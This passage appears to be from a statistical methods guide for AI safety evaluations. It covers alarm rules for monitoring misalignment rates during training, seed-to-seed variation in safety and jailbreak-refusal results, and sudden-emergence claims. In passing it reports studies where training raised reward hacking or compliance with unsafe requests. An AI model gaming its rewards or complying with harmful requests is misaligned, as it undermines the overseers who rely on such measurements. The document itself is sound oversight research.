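### Monitoring while training continues

The tests so far assume that the run has finished. An evaluator monitoring a run in progress looks at the data many times and may stop at the first alarm. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) warns that repeated tests on accumulating data increase the total false alarm rate. With an ordinary 5% test after each of 20 equal batches, that rate reaches about 25%.

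A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, that all contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%. An ordinary 95% interval is guaranteed only for a sample size fixed in advance. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains how to build confidence sequences from bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets at fair odds against the claim that the misalignment rate is at most 5%. If the claim is true, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, so the evaluator can check the balance after every response and raise an alarm at $20.

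A simple bet doubles the money after each misaligned response and multiplies it by 0.90/0.95 = 0.947 after any other. If the true rate is 10%, the balance reaches $20 after about 150 responses on average. The guarantee holds even if the rate varies between checkpoints, as long as it never exceeds 5%. However, the evaluator must draw the questions at random, because a group of provocative questions in a fixed sequence could trigger the alarm.

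This method reacts slowly to a jump late in training. If the rate is 2% for the first 4,000 responses, the gambler loses almost everything, and a jump to 10% would then cause an alarm only after roughly 7,700 more responses.

A running version of CUSUM avoids this by resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. After each checkpoint, the evaluator adds the new count minus a reference value. Suppose the normal count is 16 and a rise to 24 would be worrying. The reference value is then 20, halfway between them. In the second invented run, the total stays at or near zero for ten checkpoints and then goes 3, 9, 10, 15. With an alarm for any total above 10, the evaluator would stop the run at checkpoint 14, although no single count up to then was above 26. In runs of 20 checkpoints with a constant rate of 4%, this rule gives a false alarm only a few percent of the time. Unlike the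 bet, the rule has no fixed limit on false alarms over an unlimited period, so the evaluator has to choose the threshold for the planned length of the run. Correlated errors make false alarms more frequent here too.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

The 5% convention takes no account of costs. To minimize the expected cost, an evaluator should raise an alarm when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − π)/π) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss),

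where π is the probability of a dangerous change before seeing the data. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if the change occurred, divided by their probability if it did not.

Suppose a safe checkpoint gives misaligned responses 5% of the time, a dangerous one does so 10% of the time, and 1 checkpoint in 20 is dangerous. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the likelihood ratio must exceed 19 to flag a checkpoint as dangerous, which requires at least 33 misaligned responses out of 400. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio only has to exceed 0.38, and 28 misaligned responses are enough. The lower threshold reduces the chance of missing a dangerous checkpoint from about 10% to 1.5%, but raises the false alarm rate from 0.4% to 5% per checkpoint, so most safe runs of 20 checkpoints would have at least one false alarm.

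A second test makes this practical. After each alarm, the evaluator samples 1,600 fresh responses from the same checkpoint and stops the run only if at least 116 are misaligned. A test of this size almost never confuses a 5% rate with a 10% rate. For a safe checkpoint, it adds about 80 responses on average to the original 400. Nearly all the remaining risk of a miss comes from the first test. These figures assume the responses are independent, so an evaluator with only eight questions would also need new questions for the second test.

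## How much results vary between seeds, and how many seeds to run

A test for streaks or jumps can show that a behavior rate changed during one training run, but a run with a new seed might not show the same change. How many seeds a researcher needs depends on how much results usually vary between seeds.

### Repeated pre-training runs

For PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues took existing models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and trained each size nine more times. This made 50 runs with 154 checkpoints each. Within a size, average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was nearly the same for most seeds, but the individual answers agreed much less. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa,

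κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for agreement no better than chance. From about step 10,000 onward, runs of the same size had a kappa of about 0.5. On a test with four equally likely options, this means the same answer on about 62% of the questions. Two models can therefore have the same score and get different questions right.

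Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden increases in the training error. The spikes are better evidence than the accuracy scores, because a cutoff of two standard deviations will flag a few scores by chance when applied to many. A study that used three of these ten seeds, picked at random, would have had a 47% chance of missing both outliers. Even ten runs give only a rough idea of how common such failures are, since the exact 95% confidence interval for 2 cases in 10 is 3% to 56%.

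For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten larger models, with seven billion weights each, that differed only in their starting weights. The table gives results for five of their 13 tests, in percentage points. Seed variation is the standard deviation between runs, averaged over 21 checkpoints. The last column is the standard error due to the limited number of questions, calculated from the paper's 95% intervals.

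| Test | Questions | Average score | Seed variation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 5,000 | 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Madaan and colleagues note that seed variation is generally well below the 95% interval, which extends almost two standard errors to each side. But seed variation exceeds one standard error on five of the 13 tests, including MMLU and MATH. On MMLU, the models were still close to guessing. When the researchers scored the text of each answer instead of its letter, seed variation fell from 0.57 to 0.22 points, so part of it came from the test's format. Fine-tuning can be noisier. *Thinking in a Low-Resource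 Language*, a 2026 account of training a reasoning model, reports variation between runs of about twice the usual error bar.

Heineman and colleagues later trained 20 models with a billion weights, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Tests that varied more between these runs also tended to vary more among the final checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). The checkpoints of one run can therefore show which tests are noisy, but not how far that run is from the average of all runs trained the same way.

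### When seed variation is harmless

Some of the variation between seeds comes from which examples are in the test set, not from differences in model quality. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) reports results from training a small image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. Accuracy on 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then scored every model on each half of the test images separately. The top quarter of models on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

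The reason is that the models' errors on different images were almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the models classified one difficult image correctly, and 60.7% did so for another. If these results were independent, 21.97% of models would get both right, and the actual share was 21.83%. Each model gets a different random selection of difficult images right, which changes its score on a particular test but hardly affects its accuracy on images in general. Jordan estimates the real variance between models by subtracting this effect:

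real variance ≈ variance of test scores between runs − (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)/n²,

where n is the number of images and vᵢ is the variance between runs of the result on image i. The real standard deviation was only 0.03 points. For training like this, one run per method is almost enough.

Jordan also found that the models really differ in two situations. One is when training is unstable. Among 1,000 fine-tuning runs of a large version of BERT, the real standard deviation was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for a smaller version. The other is when the test data differs from the training data. For 1,000 classifiers trained on photographs, the real standard deviation was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 points on sketches. Safety evaluations often combine both situations, because they test fine-tuned models on adversarial prompts unlike most of their training data.

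### Why averages can be stable while behavior is not

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the copies on pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. They attribute this range to the many different settings of the weights that fit the training data equally well. Which setting a run reaches depends on chance, and the settings can behave very differently on sentences whose answers the training data doesn't determine.

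Correlation between questions explains why the standard test hid this. If a test has n questions with one response to each, the variance of the score between seeds is

(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where v is the variance of the result on a single question and ρ is the correlation between results on different questions across seeds. In Jordan's main experiment ρ was close to zero, so departures on individual questions canceled out. For a behavior with a 5% rate and 400 questions, the standard deviation is 1.1 points if ρ is zero and 3.3 points if ρ is only 0.02.

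A broad accuracy test covers many loosely related skills, which keeps ρ small. A safety test often checks one tendency in many forms, so if a seed makes the model slightly more willing to comply, results on all the questions move together. Adding more questions of the same kind then barely reduces the variation between seeds.

Sellam and colleagues tested 25 BERT models on identifying whom a pronoun in a sentence refers to. Overall accuracy varied little, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points. The correlation between a model's answers and the real shares of men and women in different jobs varied much more, from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pre-training seed. The test covers only 60 occupations, so some of that range is measurement noise, but the researchers attribute a large part of it to the seed.

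### Safety behavior across seeds

To measure how repeatable safety scores are after fine-tuning, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, each cut to 14,624 examples. They ran five seeds for each model and dataset and saved five checkpoints per run, for a total of 100 checkpoints. Another 50 came from Llama runs on the same questions, but with answers that the original Llama model had generated.

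In every combination of model and original dataset, fine-tuning substantially increased the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled. The increase varied with the seed, the number of passes over the data and the dataset. Training on Llama's own answers raised the share far less than training on the original ones. With the Dolly questions, it made the model safer than the original model after one pass, but slightly less safe by the end. The new content of the training data therefore seems to matter more than the process of fine-tuning.

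Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average rate for the Llama models and made no visible difference for the Mistral models. But the ranges across the five Llama seeds overlapped so much between the two temperatures that a study with one seed could have found the opposite. In a smaller experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini became safer on average after fine-tuning, probably because OpenAI adds its own safeguards. Its scores also varied widely between seeds.

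The largest gap between two seeds, 0.73 against 0.82, needs the same caution as the largest step in a series. If the 440 verdicts behind each rate were independent, sampling alone would give the rates a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and five equally safe models would show a gap this large about 1% of the time. There were about 40 such comparisons (four combinations, five checkpoints and two temperatures), so one gap of this size could be chance. The real sampling error is smaller, because models respond to many prompts the same way every time. A real difference between the seeds is therefore plausible, but this gap alone doesn't establish it.

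Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used 150 models to measure how much the pre-training dataset and the random seeds each contribute to differences in how often models fail to refuse. (A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request to get past a model's safety training.) They pre-trained models on 25 datasets with three seeds each, then gave each of the 75 resulting models the same safety training with two further seeds. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance, the pre-training seed for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain; the interval for the dataset's share runs from 12% to 70%.

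The pre-training run had an even stronger influence on which prompts a model failed to refuse. Failure rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984 between two models built on the same pre-training run. The correlation was 0.811 for different runs on the same data, hardly more than the 0.779 for runs on different data. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pre-training run with its original seed, the correlation was still only 0.844, because tiny differences in how processors carry out the calculations produced a noticeably different model.

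Seed variation is sometimes small. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), harmful response rates had standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 points across three seeds, smaller than the main differences between training methods. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three training recipes. The largest gap between seeds was 2.3 points for harmful responses but 8 points for refusals of harmless requests.

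Some training methods are much less predictable. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a method that reduced reward hacking (gaming a training reward) by 27.7 points on average. The standard deviation between runs was 28.6 points, and reward hacking increased in roughly a fifth of the runs.

*Why2Speak* (2026) used reinforcement learning and measured how strongly a model's decisions depended on its written reasoning. With one of the two rewards, three seeds gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each effect was statistically significant within its own run, but they were not all in the same direction. The average is +0.03, with a 95% interval from about −0.20 to +0.26 when each run counts as one observation.

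### Why more responses cannot replace more seeds

Suppose a researcher trains S runs with different seeds and samples m responses from each. If the responses are independent, the variance of the average rate is

τ²/S + p(1 − p)/(S × m),

where p is the average rate and τ is the standard deviation of the runs' true rates. More responses reduce only the second term. More seeds reduce both. The table assumes an average rate of 5% and a τ of 2 percentage points.

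| Seeds | Responses per seed | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 2.3 points |
| 1 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 2.0 points |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 0.7 points |

Ten seeds with 40 responses each give a better estimate of the method's average than one seed with 40,000 responses.

The formula leaves out the noise from the choice of questions, which running more seeds doesn't reduce because every run answers the same questions. Adding new questions reduces both this noise and the part of τ that comes from each model happening to do better or worse on particular questions.

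Safety training usually starts from one pre-trained model, and a researcher who repeats only the safety training misses the variation between pre-training runs. Chang and colleagues found that a single model estimates the average for its dataset with a standard error of 3.44 points. Using three models from different pre-training runs reduces this to 1.99 points, the expected 3.44/√3. If the variance divides between the two kinds of seed as it did in their analysis, the standard error would not fall below about 2.7 points, however many safety-training seeds were run on one pre-trained model. This limit matters for claims about pre-training data, but most fine-tuning studies make claims about one pre-trained model, and for those, varying the safety-training seeds is the right approach.

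To plan a study, a researcher needs a value for τ. Subtracting p(1 − p)/m from the variance of the measured rates gives an estimate of τ², but this estimate is imprecise with only a few seeds. With three seeds, the 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate. With ten seeds, it runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. The low standard deviation in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, 1.3 points across three seeds, is therefore compatible with a true value of 8 points. A standard deviation is also a poor summary of bimodal results, where runs form two separate clusters.

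### Dividing a fixed budget

If a training run costs C and a response costs c, including the judge, the lowest variance for a given budget comes from sampling

m = √((C/c) × p(1 − p)/τ²)

responses per run and spending the rest on more runs. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini in 2025, one run on Alpaca cost $17.42 and one on Dolly $37.95. Suppose a run costs $20, a response costs half a cent, and the rate and τ are again 5% and 2 points. The formula then gives about 690 responses per run. The table shows how a budget of $200 could be divided.

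| Seeds | Spent on training | Responses per seed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 36,000 | 2.0 points |
| 2 | $40 | 16,000 | 1.4 points |
| 5 | $100 | 4,000 | 0.9 points |
| 8 | $160 | 1,000 | 0.75 points |
| 9 | $180 | 444 | 0.75 points |

Small departures from the best division matter little, so a rough guess for τ is good enough. If τ were only 0.5 points, the formula would give about 2,800 responses per run, and the budget would cover six seeds.

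For large pre-training runs, there is hardly any trade-off between more runs and more responses. According to Chang and colleagues, each of Madaan's seven-billion-weight runs took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a processor for AI training. At an assumed $2 an hour, each run cost about $30,000. The formula then gives about 27,000 responses, which cost $133. The evaluator should take as many responses as are useful, because saving on them would not pay for another run.

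A researcher must also choose between running more seeds and testing more models. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to weigh single runs of five models against five runs of one model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and dataset with one seed each, and states that its intervals leave out most variation between runs. This design can still support a claim about the average across combinations, since seed effects partly cancel, but it provides weak evidence that one particular model is more vulnerable than another.

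### When every seed is clean

Safety researchers often care less about the average rate than about how often a training method produces a bad model. Suppose they define in advance what counts as a bad run, and none of S independent runs is bad. The 95% upper bound on q, the share of all possible runs that are bad, then comes from the same calculation as the bound for a behavior that never appears in n responses:

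q = 1 − 0.05^(1/S).

| Clean seeds | Upper bound on the share of bad runs | Chance of seeing no bad run if 10% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 81% |
| 3 | 63% | 73% |
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% |

Two clean seeds are compatible with a method that fails most of the time. Bringing the bound down to 5% takes 59 clean runs.

Sampling more responses makes the classification of each run more reliable, but it can't lower the bound. With 400 responses, an evaluator has a 98% chance of seeing at least one case from a run that misbehaves 1% of the time, but only a 33% chance if the run misbehaves 0.1% of the time.

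The bound assumes no other knowledge about the method. Good evidence from similar methods could justify more confidence, though in PolyPythias two runs at the largest model size were outliers even though none of the 40 runs of smaller models were.

### Comparing two training methods

When a researcher compares two methods with S seeds each, both averages have seed noise. To detect a difference of d with 80% power, each method needs about

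S = 15.7 × (τ² + p(1 − p)/m)/d²

seeds, plus one or two because the researcher has to estimate the variation from the same data. With 400 responses per run and the rates assumed above, a difference of 5 points takes about 5 seeds per method, 3 points takes 10, and 2 points takes 22.

Comparing methods using one model each is often misleading. Chang and colleagues compared every pair of datasets this way, and 23.4% of the comparisons ranked the two datasets differently from the averages of all six models per dataset.

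With few seeds, 1.96 standard errors are not enough for a 95% interval, because the standard error is a rough estimate. The multiplier is 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three and 2.8 for five. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compares two ways of labeling training data by pairing runs with the same seed and taking the difference within each pair. It has five pairs, so it uses the 2.8 multiplier. On one refusal test, the differences averaged −5.11 points with a standard deviation of only 0.34, so five seeds were enough to give an interval of about 0.4 points on each side.

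Pairing helps most when both versions start from the same trained weights. Sellam and colleagues gave each of their 25 BERT models extra training on text with gendered pronouns swapped. The correlation with real job statistics fell from 0.42 to 0.26 on average. The ranges before and after overlapped, but most individual models improved, and the paired test gave a p-value of 0.001. Pairing two separate pre-training runs by seed number would probably help little, since even an exact repeat of a run can produce a noticeably different model.

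A permutation test can compare two methods by shuffling whole runs between them. With five runs per method, there are 252 ways to assign the runs. In only two of these can every run of one method score above every run of the other, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. With three runs per method, the minimum is 0.10, so no result can be significant at the 5% level. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of misalignment after reinforcement learning, first pooled evaluation scores from all runs, then added an analysis with one score per run because pooling can understate the variation between runs. Its main comparisons reached the 0.008 minimum for five runs per method.

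Sellam and colleagues also developed the Multi-Bootstrap, which accounts for both seeds and test questions by repeatedly resampling them with replacement and recalculating the difference between methods each time. They used it to test whether swapping pronouns from the start of pre-training works better than adding the swapped text at the end. The p-value was 0.132. It fell to 0.053 when they ignored the variation between seeds and to 0.005 when they ignored the choice of questions.

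*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that resamples the seeds and then the prompts within each seed. If each seed gets a different draw of prompts, the noise from shared prompts partly averages out, and the interval is too narrow for a claim about new prompts. Drawing one set of prompts for all seeds in each resample avoids this.

### Choosing the best or worst seed

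A developer who trains ten seeds might release the one with the lowest measured misalignment rate, but that rate is partly luck. If the average rate is 5%, τ is 2 points and each run has 400 responses, the lowest of the ten measured rates is about 1.5% on average, while the chosen model's true rate is about 2.3%. If τ is only 0.5 points, the lowest measured rate is about 3.2% and the true rate is about 4.7%, so the chosen model is barely better than the average seed.

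An unbiased estimate of a chosen seed's performance requires fresh responses, as with the largest step in a series. The questions must also be new, because a model can be lucky with a particular set. In Jordan's fine-tuning experiment, the top 15% of seeds for the smaller BERT model on one set of questions were only 0.09 points better than average on another. For the larger model, the differences between seeds were real, so choosing a good seed did produce a better model. But a chosen seed's score is never a fair estimate of what the method usually produces.

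Reporting only the worst seed has the opposite bias, which grows with the number of runs. Under the same assumptions with a τ of 2 points, the highest measured rate averages 6.9% in a study with 3 seeds and 9.3% in a study with 20. A reader comparing the two could wrongly conclude that the larger study had used a more dangerous method. The worst run is still worth retesting, because if its high rate holds up, the method can produce such a model. Reporting the rate for every seed shows readers both the typical result and the extremes.

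## Judging claims that an ability emerges suddenly

Claims of emergence are usually based on comparisons between models of different sizes, with a single training run at each size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For instance, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero on a test of short arithmetic problems, but the 13-billion-weight version did far better. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size, but Google's PaLM did once it had 540 billion weights. Extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted either improvement. If dangerous abilities emerge the same way, tests of small models give little warning about large ones.

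Such curves can show a sudden jump even when the ability improves steadily. This can happen because the scoring rule is strict, or by chance when there is only one run per model size.

### How scoring can create a jump

Suppose a correct answer is 40 tokens long, and a model has the same chance of getting each token right, independently of the others. An exact-match score counts the answer as correct only if all 40 tokens are right.

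| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 0.01% |
| 90% | 4 | 1.5% |
| 95% | 2 | 13% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 67% |

The number of wrong tokens halves from the first row to the second, but the exact-match score barely rises. Most of the score's increase comes at the end, when the model already makes few errors.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many reported jumps arise this way. In their model, exact-match accuracy is roughly the per-token accuracy raised to the power of the answer's length. This assumes that token errors are independent, and they acknowledge that real errors aren't. If errors tend to occur in the same answers, the exact-match score is higher than the formula predicts and rises less steeply.

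A small test makes the jump look sharper. A model with 80% accuracy per token would average about one exact match per 7,500 questions. On a 100-question test, it would almost certainly score zero and seem to lack the ability completely.

To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues gave four GPT-3 models two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. On the longer answers, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased. When they counted wrong tokens in the same answers, performance improved smoothly. When they tested more problems, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. But the largest model had 26 times as many weights as the next largest, so four points can't show much about the shape of the curve between them.

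Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier list had found in BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two rules. A direct comparison on Google's LaMDA models is more convincing, because the jumps in the multiple-choice score disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues add that with 220 tests, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families, there are so many combinations to search that some would show a jump by chance.

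Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss, a continuous measure of prediction error, improved at model sizes where accuracy was still close to guessing. They thought scoring could only partly explain the jumps at best, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where no answer can be partly correct. But the multiple-choice score also has a threshold, as the LaMDA comparison shows.

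*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) offers a stronger reply by comparing scoring rules on two collections of exam questions. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all start to improve only once the model's pre-training loss falls below a certain level, so continuous scoring doesn't remove every threshold. But a point where a flat curve begins to rise is weaker evidence that an ability emerges suddenly than a jump is, because the rise can be gradual.

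Behavior rates have the same problem whenever they count responses that a judge scores below a cutoff, such as the alignment score of 30 that Nghiem and colleagues use. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and their average falls steadily from 80 to 70, 60 and 50 over four checkpoints. The misalignment rate is then 0.04%, 0.4%, 2.3% and 9.1%, or about 0, 2, 9 and 36 misaligned responses in samples of 400. These counts look like a sudden onset, but a plot of the average score would show a steady decline.

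The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a pass/fail score but improves steadily under a finer one. The answer depends on what the score is used for. A computer program with one wrong token may not run, so a pass/fail score can be the right measure of what users can do with a model. A continuous score is better for predicting the next model's performance or deciding whether the model itself changed abruptly.

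### When runs form two clusters

Even with a continuous score, one run per size can produce a jump by chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on two tasks, with 200 seeds at each size for addition and 250 for counting. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained the counting models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested whether they could produce sequences of 60.

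At many model sizes the results were bimodal, with some runs doing well on the longer problems and others doing badly. On the addition task, Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if its accuracy was above 20%. As models grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy of those runs both rose mostly gradually. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size.

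Suppose a study does one training run at each of five model sizes, where a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 5%, and the chance of success rises steadily with size.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 10% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 70% | 64.5% |
| 5 (largest) | 90% | 81.5% |

The average rises by 17 points with each step up in model size. But a researcher who trains one model per size has a 57% chance of seeing a clean jump, with failures at the smaller sizes and successes at the larger ones, and a 41% chance of seeing some larger model fail where a smaller one succeeded. If two researchers both find a clean jump, they will place it at different sizes about 70% of the time.

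Smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones in published comparisons. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion weights did better than guessing while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models didn't. They suggest that PaLM had better training data or a better architecture. The difference could also be due to luck, which one training run per model can't rule out.

Chance can also make an ability seem to get worse as models grow. In the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as Zhao and colleagues made the models wider. The average among successful runs rose throughout, so accuracy fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

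An ability can require a minimum model size, though that size may be well below the one at which most runs succeed. In the experiments, one-layer models never succeeded on the longer counting sequences, however wide they were, although their accuracy on the lengths they were trained on was nearly perfect. On the addition task, highly successful runs appeared suddenly once models had three layers.

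Zhao and colleagues also checked whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters. For each addition problem, they took the loss on the token that the model predicted worst, then averaged these losses over all problems. The runs still formed two clusters on this continuous score.

### The evidence from larger models

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took trained models from the Qwen2.5 family and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained all the weights on mixes of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. For the model with half a billion weights, they repeated this with 80 seeds for each mix.

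With 5% exam questions in the mix, most runs scored close to zero. With 10%, the runs formed two clusters, one scoring near zero and the other 25% or above. With more than 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher. The loss on the exam questions also formed clusters at 10% (p < 0.001 in a test for more than one peak). The distribution of loss on the training text had a single smooth peak, so the clusters were specific to the exam.

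The clusters differ mainly in a modest ability to answer multiple-choice questions in the right format. Guessing gives 25%, and the runs near zero scored lower because they didn't produce valid answers. Some runs in the upper cluster had also recovered some knowledge, but the clusters don't show that models gain knowledge suddenly.

Partial resetting is also an imperfect substitute for a new pre-training run. All 80 copies start with the same lower layers, so the experiment misses any differences that arise earlier in pre-training. It may also exaggerate failures, because each copy has only a short time to relearn what the reset removed. The main comparison varies the training data, not the model size. A model with 1.5 billion weights more reliably reached at least about 25%, but its advantage could come partly from extra training, since it made five passes through the data and the smaller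 model made only two.

A third experiment avoids the resetting problem because Zhao and colleagues trained the models from scratch, with 80 seeds per setting. The models learned to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so the question starts with "Does". A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead starts with "Doesn't". The question examples in the training data fit both rules. On sentences that distinguish the rules, most six-layer models scored 100%, while some scored 0%. The three-layer models' scores formed one cluster around 70%.

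In the same experiment, the average over seeds jumped from near zero to about 80% when Zhao and colleagues raised the share of sentences that favor the correct rule to 10%. The average may therefore not be smooth, because the chance of success can itself change steeply. Only repeated runs can distinguish such a change from luck in a single run.

### Testing for two clusters

The p-value for Qwen2.5 came from Hartigan's dip test. The test takes the cumulative distribution of the runs' scores (the share of runs at or below each score) and finds the closest single-peaked distribution. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the two. To get a p-value, the researcher compares this dip with the dips of random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution. This comparison is demanding because a uniform distribution is already almost two-peaked.

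The dip test needs many runs. For two tight clusters, the dip is about half the share of runs in the smaller one. If two of ten runs fail, the dip is about 0.10, below the roughly 0.14 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 80 runs, the threshold falls to about 0.05, so the smaller cluster needs only slightly more than a tenth of the runs. Sampling noise in each run's score spreads the clusters, making them harder to detect. A significant result shows that the distribution has more than one peak, but not how many it has or what separates them.

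A two-component mixture gives more information. It describes the scores as

q × (distribution of successful runs) + (1 − q) × (distribution of failed runs),

and estimates the chance of success q along with the center and spread of each cluster. The researcher then checks whether two components fit much better than one. The usual thresholds for comparing models don't apply here, because with only one cluster q has no meaning, so the researcher should simulate data from the one-component model and see how much a second component improves the fit by chance. A mixture of bell curves can also mistake one lopsided cluster for two, which makes the dip test a useful check.

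When the clusters are obvious, the researcher can count successes. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) notes that even ten successes in ten runs leave an exact 95% interval of 69% to 100% for the success rate q. If one model size succeeds in seven of ten runs and a larger one in ten of ten, the difference has a p-value of about 0.21.

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) shows how easily single runs can mislead. It studies grokking, in which a model fits its training examples and only later starts to solve new ones. In a model with about 12,000 weights, early single runs suggested that the number of processor threads determined whether the model learned. Across 300 paired runs, changing the thread count reversed the outcome in 49 but did not detectably change the overall success rate. One task also seemed too hard for the model,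 which failed with all ten seeds when the training data covered 8% of possible problems. With 40% coverage, the same model learned the task almost perfectly.

### When an ability appears during training

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for onsets within the PolyPythias pre-training runs, ten for each of five model sizes. Their four tasks were to complete the second copy of a repeated string of text, finish a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and work out which of two people a sentence refers to. A run passed if its final checkpoint gave the correct token the highest probability.

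On the string task, all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never did. Successful runs of the same size began to succeed at widely scattered points in training, though larger models succeeded earlier on average. These models were pre-trained in full, so the results support Zhao and colleagues' finding without relying on partial resetting.

The onsets also looked abrupt under a continuous measure, the probability of the correct token, which stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so "abrupt" here means within 0.7% of the run.

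To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues examined attention heads, the parts of a model that control how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the string task, one important head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token the model should copy. The researchers recorded the attention patterns at the first successful checkpoint and inserted them into the previous checkpoint without changing its weights. They tried this with each head separately, then combined up to 16 of the heads that had helped most. This restored most of the missing ability, and using more heads restored more.

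This is better evidence of a cause than a graph in which attention and ability change together. It suggests that the rest of the earlier model was nearly ready. But Baherwani and colleagues took the inserted patterns from the same example they used to measure success, and a pattern that points to the token to be copied already contains much of the answer. They also chose the heads for their effect on that example, so the combined effect would probably be smaller on a new one.

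### One example per task

Each of these onsets comes from a single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues chose this design because onsets varied across examples of the same task, which made trends and important heads harder to find. But this variation is a reason to use more examples, because an onset for one prompt shows when the model got that prompt right, which may be well before or after it can do the task in general.

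Their check with several examples supports part of the explanation. For pairs of string-copying examples in the largest models, the sets of 16 important heads overlapped nearly five times as much as random sets would. The overlap varied widely between runs and was only 1.4 times the random level in one. The check was limited to the seven of ten runs that solved every example. All ten had passed the original test, so the other three seem to have failed at least one other example of the same task.

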